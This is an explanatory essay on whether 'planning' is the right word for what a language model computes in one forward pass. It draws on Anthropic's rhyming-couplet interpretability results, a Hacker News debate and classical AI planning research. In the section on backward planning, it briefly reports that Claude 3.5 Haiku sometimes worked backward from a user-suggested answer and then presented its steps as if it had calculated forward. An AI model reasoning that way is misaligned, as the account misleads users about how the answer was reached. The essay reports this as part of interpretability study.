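# Is "planning" the right word for what a language model computes in a single forward pass?

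## What happens in one forward pass, and what is disputed

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To produce each token, it runs its input through a fixed series of computations, called a forward pass. In March 2025, Anthropic published evidence that its model Claude 3.5 Haiku internally represents a rhyme word before writing the line that ends in that word. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) called this planning, as did Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025).

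Commenters on Hacker News, a programmers' forum, objected to the word "planning" the same month, in a thread named after Anthropic's summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*. Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic, defended the word there to readers who accepted much of the mechanism but doubted that it amounted to planning. The dispute is partly about definitions, but also about what a forward pass can do and how well researchers can tell what happens inside one.

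### From tokens to a prediction

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and adds information about the token's position in the text. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, has 126 layers and 16,384 numbers in each vector, according to Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2025).

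For each position in the text, the model computes a vector, called the residual stream, that starts as the token's embedding and that every layer adds to. In the early layers, this vector mostly represents the token at that position, but by the last layers it usually represents the next token, because training adjusts the whole network to predict that token.

Two sorts of component do the adding. A feedforward network, or MLP, works on the state at a single position and takes no other input. Attention moves information from one position to another, and nothing else in the model does. For every position, an attention layer computes three vectors from the running state: a query, a key and a value. To update position i, it compares the query there with the key at each position j, up to and including i itself:

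score(i, j) = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d

The product of query and key is large when the two vectors point the same way, and d is the number of entries in the key. The softmax then converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The layer multiplies each position's value by its weight, sums the results, applies another learned transformation and adds the output to the running state at i. The keys are used to determine which positions supply information, and the values contain that information. Positions later than i get a weight of zero, so no information flows backwards through the text. A layer has many "attention heads" that do this in parallel, 128 of them in Llama 3.1 405B. Each head forms its own queries, so different heads can pick out different kinds of information.

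After the last layer, the model converts the state at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the forward pass ends. A separate procedure uses those probabilities to pick a token, often the most likely one, then appends it to the text and starts the next pass.

### A short sentence, step by step

The essay *information flow in transformers* explains this with the sentence "Fido is a dog". The input is the first three words, each treated as one token. At the bottom of the stack, the third position holds only the word "a" and the fact that it is third. Many words could follow "a", but the name two places back makes "dog" likely, so the pass has to bring that information to the third position.

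Suppose the feedforward networks in the lowest layers add to the state at the first position the information that "Fido" is a typical name for a dog. Somewhat higher up, the query at "a" matches the key at "Fido" well, and the attention weights are 0.8 for "Fido" and 0.1 each for "is" and "a" itself. Most of what attention adds to the state at "a" therefore comes from "Fido", including the information about dogs. The layers above combine it with the grammatical information that a noun is due, and "dog" gets a high probability at the top. The numbers are only illustrative, and a real model would spread this computation over many heads and layers, but the design only allows information to move upward through the layers and rightward along the text.

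### Why a pass has no loops, and what it leaves behind

Within a forward pass, information never returns to a layer it has already passed through. *Turbo Connection* (2026), which proposes a change to the design, explains that if a token's higher layers fed into its own lower layers, each would need the other's result first, so the model would have to run the layers again. In an ordinary pass, layer 40 can add something to the running state that cancels what layer 10 put there, but layer 10 does not run again with the new information. The number of layers is also the same whether the next word is easy or hard to predict.

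The token just written and the keys and values of all earlier positions carry over from one pass to the next. The new token enters at the first layer, like any other. Later tokens don't affect earlier positions, so adding "dog" after "Fido is a" leaves the keys and values at those three positions unchanged. Programs therefore store them in memory, in the KV cache, and compute only the newest position in each new pass. At every layer, that computation can use the keys and values stored for the earlier positions.

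The stored keys and values serve as memory after a model outputs a token, so something that forms at one position and never appears in the text can still affect a word ten tokens later. One reader in the Hacker News thread overlooked this memory when objecting that a model cannot plan ahead because there is "nowhere to put a plan" and no memory once a token is out.

Access to this memory is limited because attention at a given layer reads only what the layer below produced at earlier positions. Information that first appears in layer 30 is therefore available to later positions only from layer 31 upwards. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) points out that this information can return to the lower layers only through the written token. The paper cites a 2024 experiment by Biran and colleagues on two-step questions, where the model needs the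 first answer to work out the second. Sometimes the first answer formed in too late a layer for the remaining layers to use it. Manually feeding it back into an earlier layer fixed up to 66% of the failures.

### How researchers look inside

The numbers in a running state have no labels. Single neurons are hard to interpret because a typical neuron responds to many unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a second network, a transcoder, to stand in for the feedforward layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku. It has 30 million units, of which only a few are active at a time. Many of them respond to one recognisable concept, such as the word "rabbit" or the state of Texas. A unit or direction that researchers can tie to a concept in this way is called a feature. Researchers name a feature by reading the passages that activate it, so the label is a human judgement and sometimes a rough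 one.

An attribution graph is a simplified diagram of which features influenced other features and the output on one prompt. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The Dallas features also promote "Austin" directly.

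Such a graph describes the substitute network, which only approximates the model. It takes the attention weights as given, so it cannot explain why a position attends to one place rather than another. Researchers also prune the graph and group its features by hand. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they treat each graph as a hypothesis to test on the model itself.

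The usual test is steering, in which researchers add or remove a feature's activity during a run and observe how the output changes. When the team suppressed the Texas features and switched on features for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that it identified the state as a step toward the answer. These interventions can be strong, though. The team suppressed features by setting them to a negative multiple of their original value, and some of the other swaps needed a larger injection before the answer changed. Steering therefore establishes that a feature can drive the output, but how much it does so in a normal run is harder to determine.

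Activation patching replaces an internal state with one from another real run, so the researcher does not have to choose how strong to make the intervention. *Attend First, Consolidate Later* (2024) gave a model the question "What is the capital of Italy?" and replaced the internal state at "Italy" with the state at "France" from another prompt. Swapping the state in the lower two-thirds of the layers made the model answer "Paris". In the top third, the answer remained "Rome", presumably because later positions already held the information needed for the answer. Patching can therefore locate a cause by layer as well as by position.

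A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's recorded internal states, without intervening in the computation, to test whether they can read some piece of information from those states, such as which rhyme a poem will use next. Success shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, yet the task requires no planning. Attention can also bring information to a position where nothing later in the computation reads it.

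The two methods can give different results. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) applied both to rhyming couplets in three families of open models. In the largest model of each family, a probe could read the coming rhyme from the state at the line break. They then replaced that state with the line-break state from a poem with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, switched to the new rhyme in 63% of samples at the most effective layer, but Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost never did. Those two models kept using the last word of the first line, and the information at the line break had almost no effect on what they wrote, even though a probe could read it.

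### "An astronomer"

Olah's example in the Hacker News thread is about as simple as a case of this kind can be. Asked "What do you call someone who studies the stars?", Claude answers "An astronomer". It produces the article in its own forward pass, before the noun. At that point "astronomer" is not in the text, but "An" is correct only if the next word begins with a vowel sound. Olah reported looking at an attribution graph for the example and finding an astronomer feature that drives "an".

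Anthropic did not publish that graph, so it would be weak evidence on its own, but Hanna and Ameisen have since published a closely related result. They gave models from the Qwen-3 family sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the natural continuation is "an accountant". In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were active before the article and fed into features that promote "an". Setting such features to zero made a correct "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made it more likely in cases where a model had failed. Neither change had much effect where the right article was the more common "a".

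In these examples, the early representation of the noun and its effect on the article both occur in a single pass. The rhyming couplet takes several passes, because the representation forms at the line break and later passes read it from the stored keys and values.

Olah called the astronomer case "a kind of very, very small scale planning". A reader with the username lsy replied that the word overstates what happens, because most people will take it to imply higher-order logical reasoning. Another, cgdl, thought planning did not have to involve higher-order reasoning but did mean some form of search, ideally with backtracking (dropping a partly built option and returning to an earlier choice). cgdl said the architecture rules this out.

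## The case for calling it planning

The main evidence for planning in a language model comes from rhyming couplets. The last word of the second line has to rhyme with the end of the first line and make sense after the words before it. Lindsey and colleagues considered two ways Claude 3.5 Haiku might meet both requirements. It might improvise, writing the line without regard for the rhyme and choosing a suitable word only at the end, but by then there may be no rhyming word that makes sense. Or it might plan, forming candidates for the last word before it starts the line and then writing a line that leads to one of them.

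According to Anthropic's summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, the researchers expected the model to improvise, with two parallel paths, one for sense and one for rhyme, meeting at the last word. A team member later qualified this in an online discussion, saying they had not doubted that models plan in general, but planning had not seemed the obvious explanation for rhyme until they saw the evidence. Because the result went against their guess, it is less likely to be a product of wishful interpretation, although the team still had to use its own judgement to label the features.

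### From "grab it" to "rabbit"

The prompt asked for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it,". Claude 3.5 Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The team took the most likely token at each step, so the wording involved no random sampling. They then built an attribution graph backward from "rabbit" and found important parts of the circuit at the line break, before the second line began. If the model had improvised, the graph should instead have shown features for rhyme and meaning coming together just before the last word.

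Features active at "it", the last word of the first line, activate features for rhyming with that sound. These activate features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit", at the line break, before the model has produced any of the second line. The candidate features then feed into features at the last position that promote "rabbit" as the next token. The full graph is messier and includes, for example, features that promote words with an "ab" sound, as in "grab".

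In the Hacker News thread *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, the commenter aithrowawaycomm thought Anthropic had not ruled out that "rabbit" became active simply because the first line mentions a carrot. Another commenter, og_kalu, replied that the carrot probably did help bring up "rabbit", but that this does not matter because the model represents the word before starting a line that ends with it.

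This reply seems right, because where a planned word came from has no bearing on whether the model uses it to write the line. A poet who thinks of a rabbit because of a carrot, and then writes a line to end in "rabbit", has still planned the line. The graph also links both candidates, "rabbit" and "habit", to the rhyming features, which weakens the objection because it shows that "rabbit" is not active only by association with "carrot". "Habit" has nothing to do with carrots. Lindsey and colleagues also found that the candidate features are active only at the line break, whereas a simple association with "carrot" would probably show up earlier, at that word or soon after it.

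### Replacing the planned word

The team then tested this mechanism by steering the model. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a new line ending in "habit", which also rhymes and makes sense. In another version, they injected a feature for "green" found in a different poem, and the model wrote a sensible line ending in "green". They sampled the line 500 times in each experiment to estimate how likely each last word was.

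The "green" line does not rhyme with "grab it", and aithrowawaycomm asked what the plan could have been, since Claude seemed to have hastily autocompleted the line. The commenter also found it inconsistent that Anthropic counted it as a sign of planning both when the model kept the rhyme after the researchers removed "rabbit" and when it lost the rhyme after they added "green".

og_kalu answered that the two interventions do different things. Suppressing "rabbit" removes one option and leaves the model to arrive at another, and because the first line is still in its context, the other option rhymes too. Injecting "green" makes the choice for the model. The researchers did not expect a rhyme from this, because they were testing whether the end of the line depends on the feature they had replaced.

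The attribution graph supports this answer. The rhyming features come before the candidates, so suppressing "rabbit" leaves them in place, still able to promote "habit". The "green" feature enters after that step, when the rhyme no longer affects which candidate is active.

aithrowawaycomm also asked why the model did not write something like "green habit". This is a good question, because the injected feature might do either of two things. If it only made the word "green" more likely, the word would probably appear at the first point in the line where an adjective fits. In the examples that Lindsey and colleagues published, "green" comes at the end, after words that prepare for it. The result is different in much smaller open models, where Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, found that a word injected at the line break nearly always opened the line if it appeared at all.

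Part of the objection still stands. The model finished a line whose last word broke the rhyme, and nothing in the computation corrected it. A person who noticed the problem halfway through would probably change the line. However, strong steering could have overridden a check for broken rhymes, so the experiment does not show whether the model has one.

### Where the planned word has its effect

The team also tested where in the text the intervention works. They suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and injected "green" at one token at a time, and each time measured how likely the line was to end in a different word. The intervention had an effect only when applied at the line break.

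Steering just before the last word would prove little because, as Jacopin points out, it can push the output directly toward the injected word even in a model that improvises. An effect that begins several words earlier is much harder to explain without planning. Jacopin also notes two weaknesses in this part of the evidence: the test of different positions used a single poem, and Lindsey and colleagues gave no figure for the strength of the steering.

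The evidence so far concerns only the last word. To test whether the planned word also affects earlier words, the team built a second graph for "like", the fourth word of the line. The same "rabbit" features feed into a group of comparison features, which are usually active before phrases such as "like a". The comparison features promote "like", which lets the line end naturally in "rabbit". When the team suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model replaced "like" with a transition that suited "habit".

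This result is the best answer to the objection that a model has "nowhere to put a plan". The stored keys and values provide a place, but this alone does not prove that the model uses them to hold a planned word. The words before "like" are the same with and without the intervention, so the change in the next word has to come from the keys and values stored at the line break. If steering had changed an earlier word in the line, that word could have led to the different ending instead.

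The reader who raised the objection, astrange, also compared the model to a computer program that has started a function and has more of it left to run. Nobody would say that such a program has planned ahead. The comparison fits the model's weights, which are the same for every poem and determine how it processes whatever comes next. But it doesn't fit the "rabbit" features, because the model activates them in response to this first line, and changing them changes the second line.

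### Twenty-five more poems

aithrowawaycomm complained that Anthropic had drawn its conclusion from one example. That is true of the summary for general readers, but the technical paper contains a larger test. Lindsey and colleagues took a random sample of 25 poems and injected the "rabbit" and "green" features into each. In 70% of cases, the model ended its line with the injected word.

One of these poems begins "The silver moon casts its gentle light". Without steering, Claude 3.5 Haiku continued with "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". Neither word rhymes with "light", and nothing in the opening line suggests a rabbit. In both cases the model also changed the start of the line so that the injected word made sense at the end.

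In another poem, the team injected "rabbit" and listed the result among its successes, although the line was "Soft and slow like a timid hare". This suggests that the feature represents something closer to the meaning of "rabbit" than to the exact word. It also suggests that the team may have counted some near misses in its 70%, but one published line isn't enough to tell how often.

### Why Lindsey, Olah and their colleagues use the word

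Lindsey and colleagues give two reasons for calling this planning. First, the model has several alternatives active at the line break, and pushing it toward one of them changes what it writes, so it does more than predict its own future output. They call this forward planning. Second, the model works back from the intended ending to the words that come before it, such as "like". They call this backward planning. Computer scientists also know it as backward chaining, a method that starts from a goal and works out what would have to come before it.

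"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes a second case of backward planning. When a user gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a difficult calculation and a suggested answer, the model sometimes worked backward from that answer to find an intermediate value that would lead to it, then presented the steps as if it had calculated forward. In both this case and the couplet, a later result determines an earlier step. But the user supplied the target in the calculation, while the model had to produce "rabbit" itself, so the couplet is better evidence that a model can form a plan of its own.

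Chris Olah made a similar argument on Hacker News. He moved from the astronomer example to the couplet because it has more of the features people associate with planning. The model generates candidate words that fit both the rhyme and the meaning, which Olah said one might call "forward search". It keeps competing candidates active in parallel and works back from them to write the words leading up to the end of the line. It also represents the candidates abstractly, using general features for a word rather than features that only cause the model to output it. The "green" feature, for example, responds to the word in many contexts and even to misspellings.

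The steering experiments give good evidence that a candidate word active at the line break affects both the last word and the words before it. The evidence for anything like search is weaker, because two candidates can be active at once without the model comparing them. Olah offered "forward search" and "backward chaining" only as possible descriptions.

Olah had also asked a wide range of colleagues, some at other institutions, what they would call the mechanism, and reported fairly widespread agreement that "planning" was the most natural term. This is a reasonable way to choose a technical term, but it is less helpful for judging whether the word would mislead the general readers Anthropic wrote its summary for, because the people Olah asked already knew how a language model works.

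### How far the evidence extends

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that the transcoder, the substitute network that supplies the features, may lack features for some planned words, or that the model may not always plan. The 70% figure does not help decide between these explanations, because it measures how often an injected word takes effect. A model could respond reliably to a word that researchers inject at the line break and still improvise most of its own rhymes.

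Anthropic's summary is less careful on this point. It lists among its findings that "Claude will plan what it will say many words ahead", without mentioning that the team found planned words in only half of the poems. It would be more accurate to say that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes plans ahead in this way when it writes rhyming verse.

The technical paper describes its examples as existence proofs, meaning that each shows a mechanism at work in a particular context but not how common it is. The team chose them from the roughly one quarter of prompts on which the method had worked, and they call the selection "undoubtedly a biased sample". Even a successful graph covers only a small fraction of what the model computes, so other mechanisms may contribute to "rabbit" without appearing in the graph, possibly including some of the improvisation the team had expected to find.

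The steering experiments are stronger evidence than the graphs, because Lindsey and colleagues ran them on Claude itself rather than on the substitute network. They also named and grouped the features before measuring the interventions' effects, so they could not adjust the labels to suit the results. They treat effects on the model's output as their most important check.

Later work has given mixed results. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Anthropic's Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found a "rabbit" plan at the same line break in a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, but their steering succeeded only about half the time. Hanna and Ameisen found little planning of this kind in couplets written by Qwen-3 models.

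### Why predicting the next word could produce planning

The couplet experiment shows what one model does, but not why training would lead a model to do it. Olah thinks that training a model only to predict the next word already rewards it for anticipating later ones, because some words are hard to predict well in any other way. Many people find the result surprising because they think of language models as "just predicting the next word", which seems to leave no reason to look further ahead. Some commenters on Hacker News attributed the result to reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for its whole response, but Olah's explanation does not depend on that stage.

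His example was Claude's answer "An astronomer", where the word that is hard to predict is the article. Training penalises a model according to the probability p that it gave to the correct token:

penalty = −ln p

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "an" is the correct article in one case out of five. A model with no information about the coming noun does best by always giving "an" a probability of 0.2 and "a" 0.8. Its average penalty is −(0.2 × ln 0.2 + 0.8 × ln 0.8), or about 0.50. A model that works out the noun first and gives the correct article a probability of 0.99 has a penalty of about 0.01. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the penalty, so it favours the second model, even though the penalty for the article depends only on the article.

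The same incentive exists wherever an early word depends on a later one. For instance, the first line of a Python function can declare the type of value the function returns, before the code that produces the value. A model that predicts this line well has to anticipate what the code will do. Similarly, poets often choose the words in the middle of a line to suit a rhyme they already have in mind, so a model that anticipates the rhyme can predict those words better.

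An incentive to plan does not show that a model has learned to plan, and Olah separated two kinds of evidence that Claude has learned to. The behavioural evidence is that Claude is much more likely to begin its answer with "An" than with "A". One reader had pointed out that any model will favour a word that starts with a vowel sound once it has written "An". Olah agreed, but said that this doesn't explain why the model chose "An". He still considered the behavioural evidence the weaker kind, because a model might produce the right article through some form of pattern matching, without representing the noun.

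The mechanistic evidence is Olah's unpublished attribution graph. Such a graph is direct evidence of whether the model represents the noun first or has only learned which article usually follows such a question. But the only account of this graph is Olah's comments in the thread, and he did not describe an accompanying steering experiment. The example is therefore best treated as an illustration of his argument. The published support comes from the couplet and from Hanna and Ameisen's "an accountant" experiments.

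The commenter bobsomers asked why this should be called looking ahead when it could be "a learned statistical artifact of the training data". The commenter argued that if English had an exception that required "a astronomer", the model would learn from its training text that "a" is more likely in passages about astronomers. Olah replied to a similar question that the model does learn the pattern from its training data. The open question is how it raises the probability of "An" for a particular question. It could have memorised a huge number of separate cases, or it could have learned a circuit that works out the noun and then selects the article.

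Olah argued that we should expect the circuit because, at some point, anticipating the next word, or the word at the end of the next line, becomes simpler and easier to learn than memorising tens of thousands of unrelated cases. A model that had memorised common questions about astronomers might fail to produce "an" when someone asked in an unusual, indirect way, but a model that first works out the noun should still succeed.

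Another reader argued that if all of this is fixed during training, the planning must really be "preplanned". Olah accepted that the model learns its planning circuits in training, but thought it could combine them in new ways. One circuit might find words that fit the subject of a poem and another words with the right sound, and together they could produce a candidate for a couplet unlike any in the training data. He called this very speculative, and the couplet experiment does not test it. One could test it by giving a model pairs of subject and rhyme that are absent from its training text and looking for a suitable candidate at the line break.

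## Two objections to the word

lsy and cgdl both wrote about Olah's astronomer example, and neither disputed that something corresponding to "astronomer" is active before Claude writes "An". lsy thought the word "planning" would lead readers to expect more than this. cgdl thought planning was a different kind of process, one that involves search.

### "Baked in by the prompt"

In the Hacker News thread *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, lsy described the example more plainly: the question produces activations that correlate with the token "astronomer", which correlates with "an", so "an" becomes more likely. lsy then compared Olah's question with the prompt "What is the indefinite article to describe 'astronomer'?" Nobody would say that a model plans when it answers this, because the noun is already in the prompt. lsy thought the computation was "almost indistinguishable" in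 the two cases, since "someone who studies the stars" also supplies "astronomer", though less directly.

In this comparison, the model takes two steps in Olah's example. It finds the word for someone who studies the stars, and then it finds the article that goes with that word. Neither step alone is planning, so anyone who defends the term "planning" has to explain why the two together should count. Claude also takes two steps to get from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and Lindsey and colleagues call that multi-step reasoning, not planning.

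One answer is that Claude is about to write the noun, so a later word determines an earlier one. By contrast, "Texas" never has to appear in the answer about Dallas, and "astronomer" doesn't have to follow the article in lsy's second prompt. Neither step is planning on its own, but that proves little, because the same is true of listing moves and scoring positions, which is how a chess program plans.

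Researchers could check whether the two computations are that similar by using attribution graphs for both prompts to see whether the same "astronomer" features drive "an" each time. cgdl asked if someone at Anthropic could compare the two cases, but Olah's reply didn't include a comparison.

lsy's phrase "baked in by the prompt" can mean two things. If a model always takes the most likely token, its prompt and its weights determine everything it writes. A chess program's move may follow from the position on the board in the same way, so this can't be what rules out planning. lsy probably meant that the question has one obvious answer, which the model only has to retrieve. That is true of "astronomer" but less true of the couplet, whose first line leaves room for both "rabbit" and "habit". Olah's decision to switch to the couplet was therefore a reasonable answer to this part of the objection.

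### What readers take the word to mean

lsy's main worry, that readers would hear a claim about higher-order reasoning, was justified in some cases. The economist Scott Cunningham wrote that language models perform "abstract reasoning, planning, and metacognition", and that Claude doesn't generate text one token at a time, which is wrong. Brad DeLong, another economist, quoted this in *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, & Co* (2025) and objected that the models are only kernel smoothers, a statistical method that predicts a new case by averaging over similar known ones. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* told its readers that Claude handles complex reasoning tasks in "ways that resemble human cognition".

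These examples show that the misunderstanding happens, but not how often. The word "planning" may not be the only cause, because Lindsey and colleagues also reported multi-step reasoning and "primitive 'metacognitive' circuits" in the same paper. Other readers understood the word more modestly. The commenter modeless was surprised that Anthropic had expected to find no planning, and couldn't see how a model would produce good rhymes without it. The commenter seems to have taken "planning" to mean little more than having the rhyme ready in advance.

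Olah replied to these comments by listing the ways in which the couplet resembles planning. He then warned that such discussions easily turn into philosophical arguments about what the word means. He said he was "pretty indifferent to what we call it" as long as people agree on the mechanism, and he invited other suggestions.

This doesn't really answer lsy, whose concern was with readers who will never study the mechanism. Elsewhere in the thread, Olah answered a complaint about words like "thinking" by pointing out that Anthropic had written the summary for a non-technical audience and put the details in two long papers. AdieuToLogic replied that it was up to the authors to clarify their claims. That seems right for "planning" too, because non-technical readers are the least able to correct a misleading word. Another commenter, cbolton, defended the summary's style and noted that it puts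 quotation marks around phrases such as "in its head". However, the summary doesn't put them around "plan" where it lists this result among its findings.

miraculixx made a stronger version of the objection, quoting the Cambridge Dictionary, which defines planning as thinking about and deciding what to do or how to do it. miraculixx took this to imply higher-order reasoning, which the model lacks, so that "planning" would be simply the wrong term. However, people also say that they planned a sentence or a route home without having reasoned about it in any demanding way. The dictionary leaves open how much thinking is necessary.

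### Learned statistics and missing definitions

A related objection is that the model has only learned a statistical regularity. bobsomers, who raised it with the "a astronomer" example, also suspected that today's models are so large because they learn a probability for every next word in every context instead of more compact general rules.

This is a factual claim, and the steering experiments are evidence against it, at least for rhyme. Injecting a single feature changed how Claude built its lines in poems on unrelated subjects. That is hard to explain if the model had only stored separate probabilities for separate contexts.

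FeepingCreature asked why a learned statistical artefact couldn't be planning, and whether human planning is anything more. The question points to a gap in the argument, because "statistical" describes where an ability came from, while "planning" describes what it does. For example, a person who learned to plan meals by copying a parent is still planning. The question doesn't show that people and models plan alike.

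aithrowawaycomm complained that Anthropic's papers made vague claims, with "no definitions, just vibes". This is too harsh, since Lindsey and colleagues do explain what they mean by forward and backward planning. They describe forward planning, for instance, as "considering multiple possibilities for what it will say well in advance of saying it".

These descriptions are informal, though, and don't specify which result would show that a model is *not* planning. "Considering" is also a strong word for two features being active at once. The later *What's the plan?* (2026), a study of rhymed poetry and question answering, is more exact. It treats planning for a goal token as a process with a forward and a backward stage, and gives a numbered definition. The definition helps researchers compare results, but it does little for lsy's general readers, who will go on using the everyday meaning.

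### Planning as search

cgdl's definition of planning, as search that ideally includes backtracking, is close to what the word means in automated planning, a branch of AI that is more than six decades old, according to NeurIPS's tutorial *Planning in the Era of Language Models*.

A classical planning program takes a starting state, a goal and a list of possible actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the program can use it, and effects, which hold afterwards. The University of Rochester's *notes on planning* trace this format to STRIPS, a planner from about 1971. Lecture slides from the University of Illinois describe two ways to search. A forward search applies every action possible in the starting state, computes the resulting states, and continues until one meets the goal. A backward search starts from the goal and determines what must have been true one step earlier.

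Blocks World, a standard test problem, shows why such a program may have to backtrack. Suppose block C is on block A, block B is beside them on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The program can move only one block at a time. If it starts with the first part of the goal, it moves C to the table and puts A on B. Now it can't put B on C, because A is on B. It has to go back to the point before it placed A, put B on C, and then put A on B.

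*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) separates two kinds of reasoning in classical planning theory. Reasoning about a single step covers whether an action is possible now and what state it leads to. Reasoning about the whole space of states covers questions such as whether the goal is still within reach. Putting A on B is a legal move, so only reasoning about the whole space can show that it comes too early.

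The best argument for cgdl's definition is that it separates planning from a well-learned response. A program that had memorised the right moves for this arrangement of blocks would produce the same sequence as one that searched, but it would fail if someone rearranged the blocks. If planning doesn't require search, it is hard to say why the memorised response is not a plan. The couplet doesn't clearly pass this test. The rhyming features activate words that already rhyme, and nobody has shown that Claude tries out an ending, finds a problem and drops it. Another reader, pas, similarly said that no algorithm generates several lines and picks the best.

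Olah's terms "forward search" and "backward chaining" come from this same field. Forward search in a classical planner passes through the states between start and goal, whereas in the couplet the candidate endings appear before any of the words that lead to them. Backward chaining fits the couplet better, since the "rabbit" features help produce "like". But a classical planner repeats this step until it reaches the starting state, and the graph for "like" shows only one such step.

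cgdl wrote that Olah's reply made sense, and now thought of the process as refinement, in which an abstract notion of the whole line becomes a finished line. cgdl still wanted to see the evidence for backward chaining. Some AI planning programs also use refinement, starting with an abstract task and breaking it down into specific actions.

Other fields use the word without requiring search. *What's the plan?* cites research on how people "plan ahead for words that they utter", where planning a word can mean just preparing it before saying it. Cognitive scientists who study multi-step decisions, however, mostly model planning as a search through a tree of options. So cgdl's definition is standard but not the only one, and writing a line of verse is arguably closer to speaking than to stacking blocks.

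cgdl also made a factual claim, that search with backtracking "can't happen during inference". Inference means running a trained model, and it includes all the passes that produce a response. Over many passes, a model can write down an attempt, reject it in writing and try another. The claim is more plausible for a single forward pass, where no layer runs twice, but even there it needs an argument.

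### Kambhampati's case against planning in language models

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who worked on planning long before language models, has argued for years that these models can't plan on their own. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), he described what they do as "universal approximate retrieval". A model reconstructs a likely answer word by word, whereas a database returns a stored answer exactly.

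On this view, solving a planning problem requires knowing the possible actions, with their preconditions and effects. It also requires the ability to assemble that knowledge into a plan that someone could carry out, even when parts of the goal interfere with each other, as in the Blocks World example. Kambhampati thinks many claims about planning in language models mistake the knowledge for this ability. A model can use general knowledge to produce a sensible-looking wedding plan whose conflicts appear only when someone tries to follow it.

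The couplet is an odd case by this standard. Its two requirements, rhyme and sense, constrain each other, but a single word satisfies both, and the model never has to undo one to achieve the other.

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) make an argument close to cgdl's in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*. A model takes the same time to produce each token, however hard the question, so it "cannot possibly be doing principled reasoning on its own". Their example is the yes-or-no question of whether a theorem follows from a set of logical statements. No procedure can settle every question of this kind in a limited time, yet the model answers as quickly as it would an easy question.

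This is a good reason to think that no single pass can solve planning problems of every size, but a weaker reason to deny that a pass can plan at all. A fixed amount of computation may be enough for a small problem, and choosing between two rhymes is a very small one.

Kambhampati and colleagues also objected to borrowed vocabulary. Tree of Thoughts used terms such as "search tree" and "expansion" for a method that prompts a model for several partial solutions and has it assess them. Kambhampati and colleagues saw "no deeper connection to search-based agents". The same complaint would apply to "forward search" in the couplet if the model does not compare its candidates.

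Their main evidence comes from tests in which a model has to write out a complete plan. Without worked examples, GPT-4 solved about 35% of 600 Blocks World problems. When the researchers replaced the names of the blocks and actions with unrelated words, it solved only one. The problems were logically the same, and ordinary planning programs can still solve them after the change. This suggests that GPT-4 depended heavily on familiar wording. But the model may still do something like planning when the wording is familiar, and people would probably also find the disguised version harder.

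Reasoning models, which write long intermediate text before they answer, did much better. Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam (2025), in *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?*, reported these results for the two versions:

| Model | Blocks World | Same problems, names disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 97% | 42.6% |
| o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% |

The reasoning models still failed on larger problems, and they also made up plans for problems that had no solution. Developers have released much stronger models since, so these failures are weak evidence of what current models can do.

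Kambhampati and colleagues accepted the improvement but explained it as "compiling reasoning into retrieval". During training, a program checks the model's attempted solutions, and the training makes successful ones more likely. The model gets better at guessing right the first time, so the checking no longer has to happen when it answers. They noted that a reasoning model still produces each token "just like it would be in a standard LLM". They wrote that "the jury is still out" on whether such models have moved beyond retrieval, a milder position than the 2024 papers took.

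The idea of compiled reasoning makes cgdl's objection more precise. A poet might try several endings and reject those that don't rhyme or make sense. A model trained on a great deal of finished verse could go straight to "rabbit" and "habit" without considering and rejecting other endings. The result would look like the product of a search that the model never performed. Whether to call such a shortcut planning is a question of usage.

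The dispute was still open in 2026. In *Reasoning Models and Planning*, an April podcast interview on Audible, Kambhampati discussed why planning is the hard subset of reasoning, and whether this later stage of training produces reasoning or only retrieval from similar cases. In June, *Planning in the LLM Era* (Katz, Kokel and colleagues, 2026) described a shift in the planning field toward using language models to write conventional planning programs, which people can verify and then run without the model. In July, *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* called it "genuinely uncertain" how much planning improves with larger models and written reasoning.

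All of this work concerns complete solutions in text. A model could fail at Blocks World and still prepare a rhyme in advance. It could also solve every problem by writing out its search, without searching within any single forward pass.

### Fact and usage

Each objection combines claims about the model or its readers with claims about what "planning" should mean. More experiments can help only with the first kind.

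| Premise | Kind | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Olah's question and lsy's second prompt need almost the same computation | Fact | Attribution graphs and steering on both prompts |
| Most readers take "planning" to mean higher-order logical reasoning | Fact about readers | A survey of readers |
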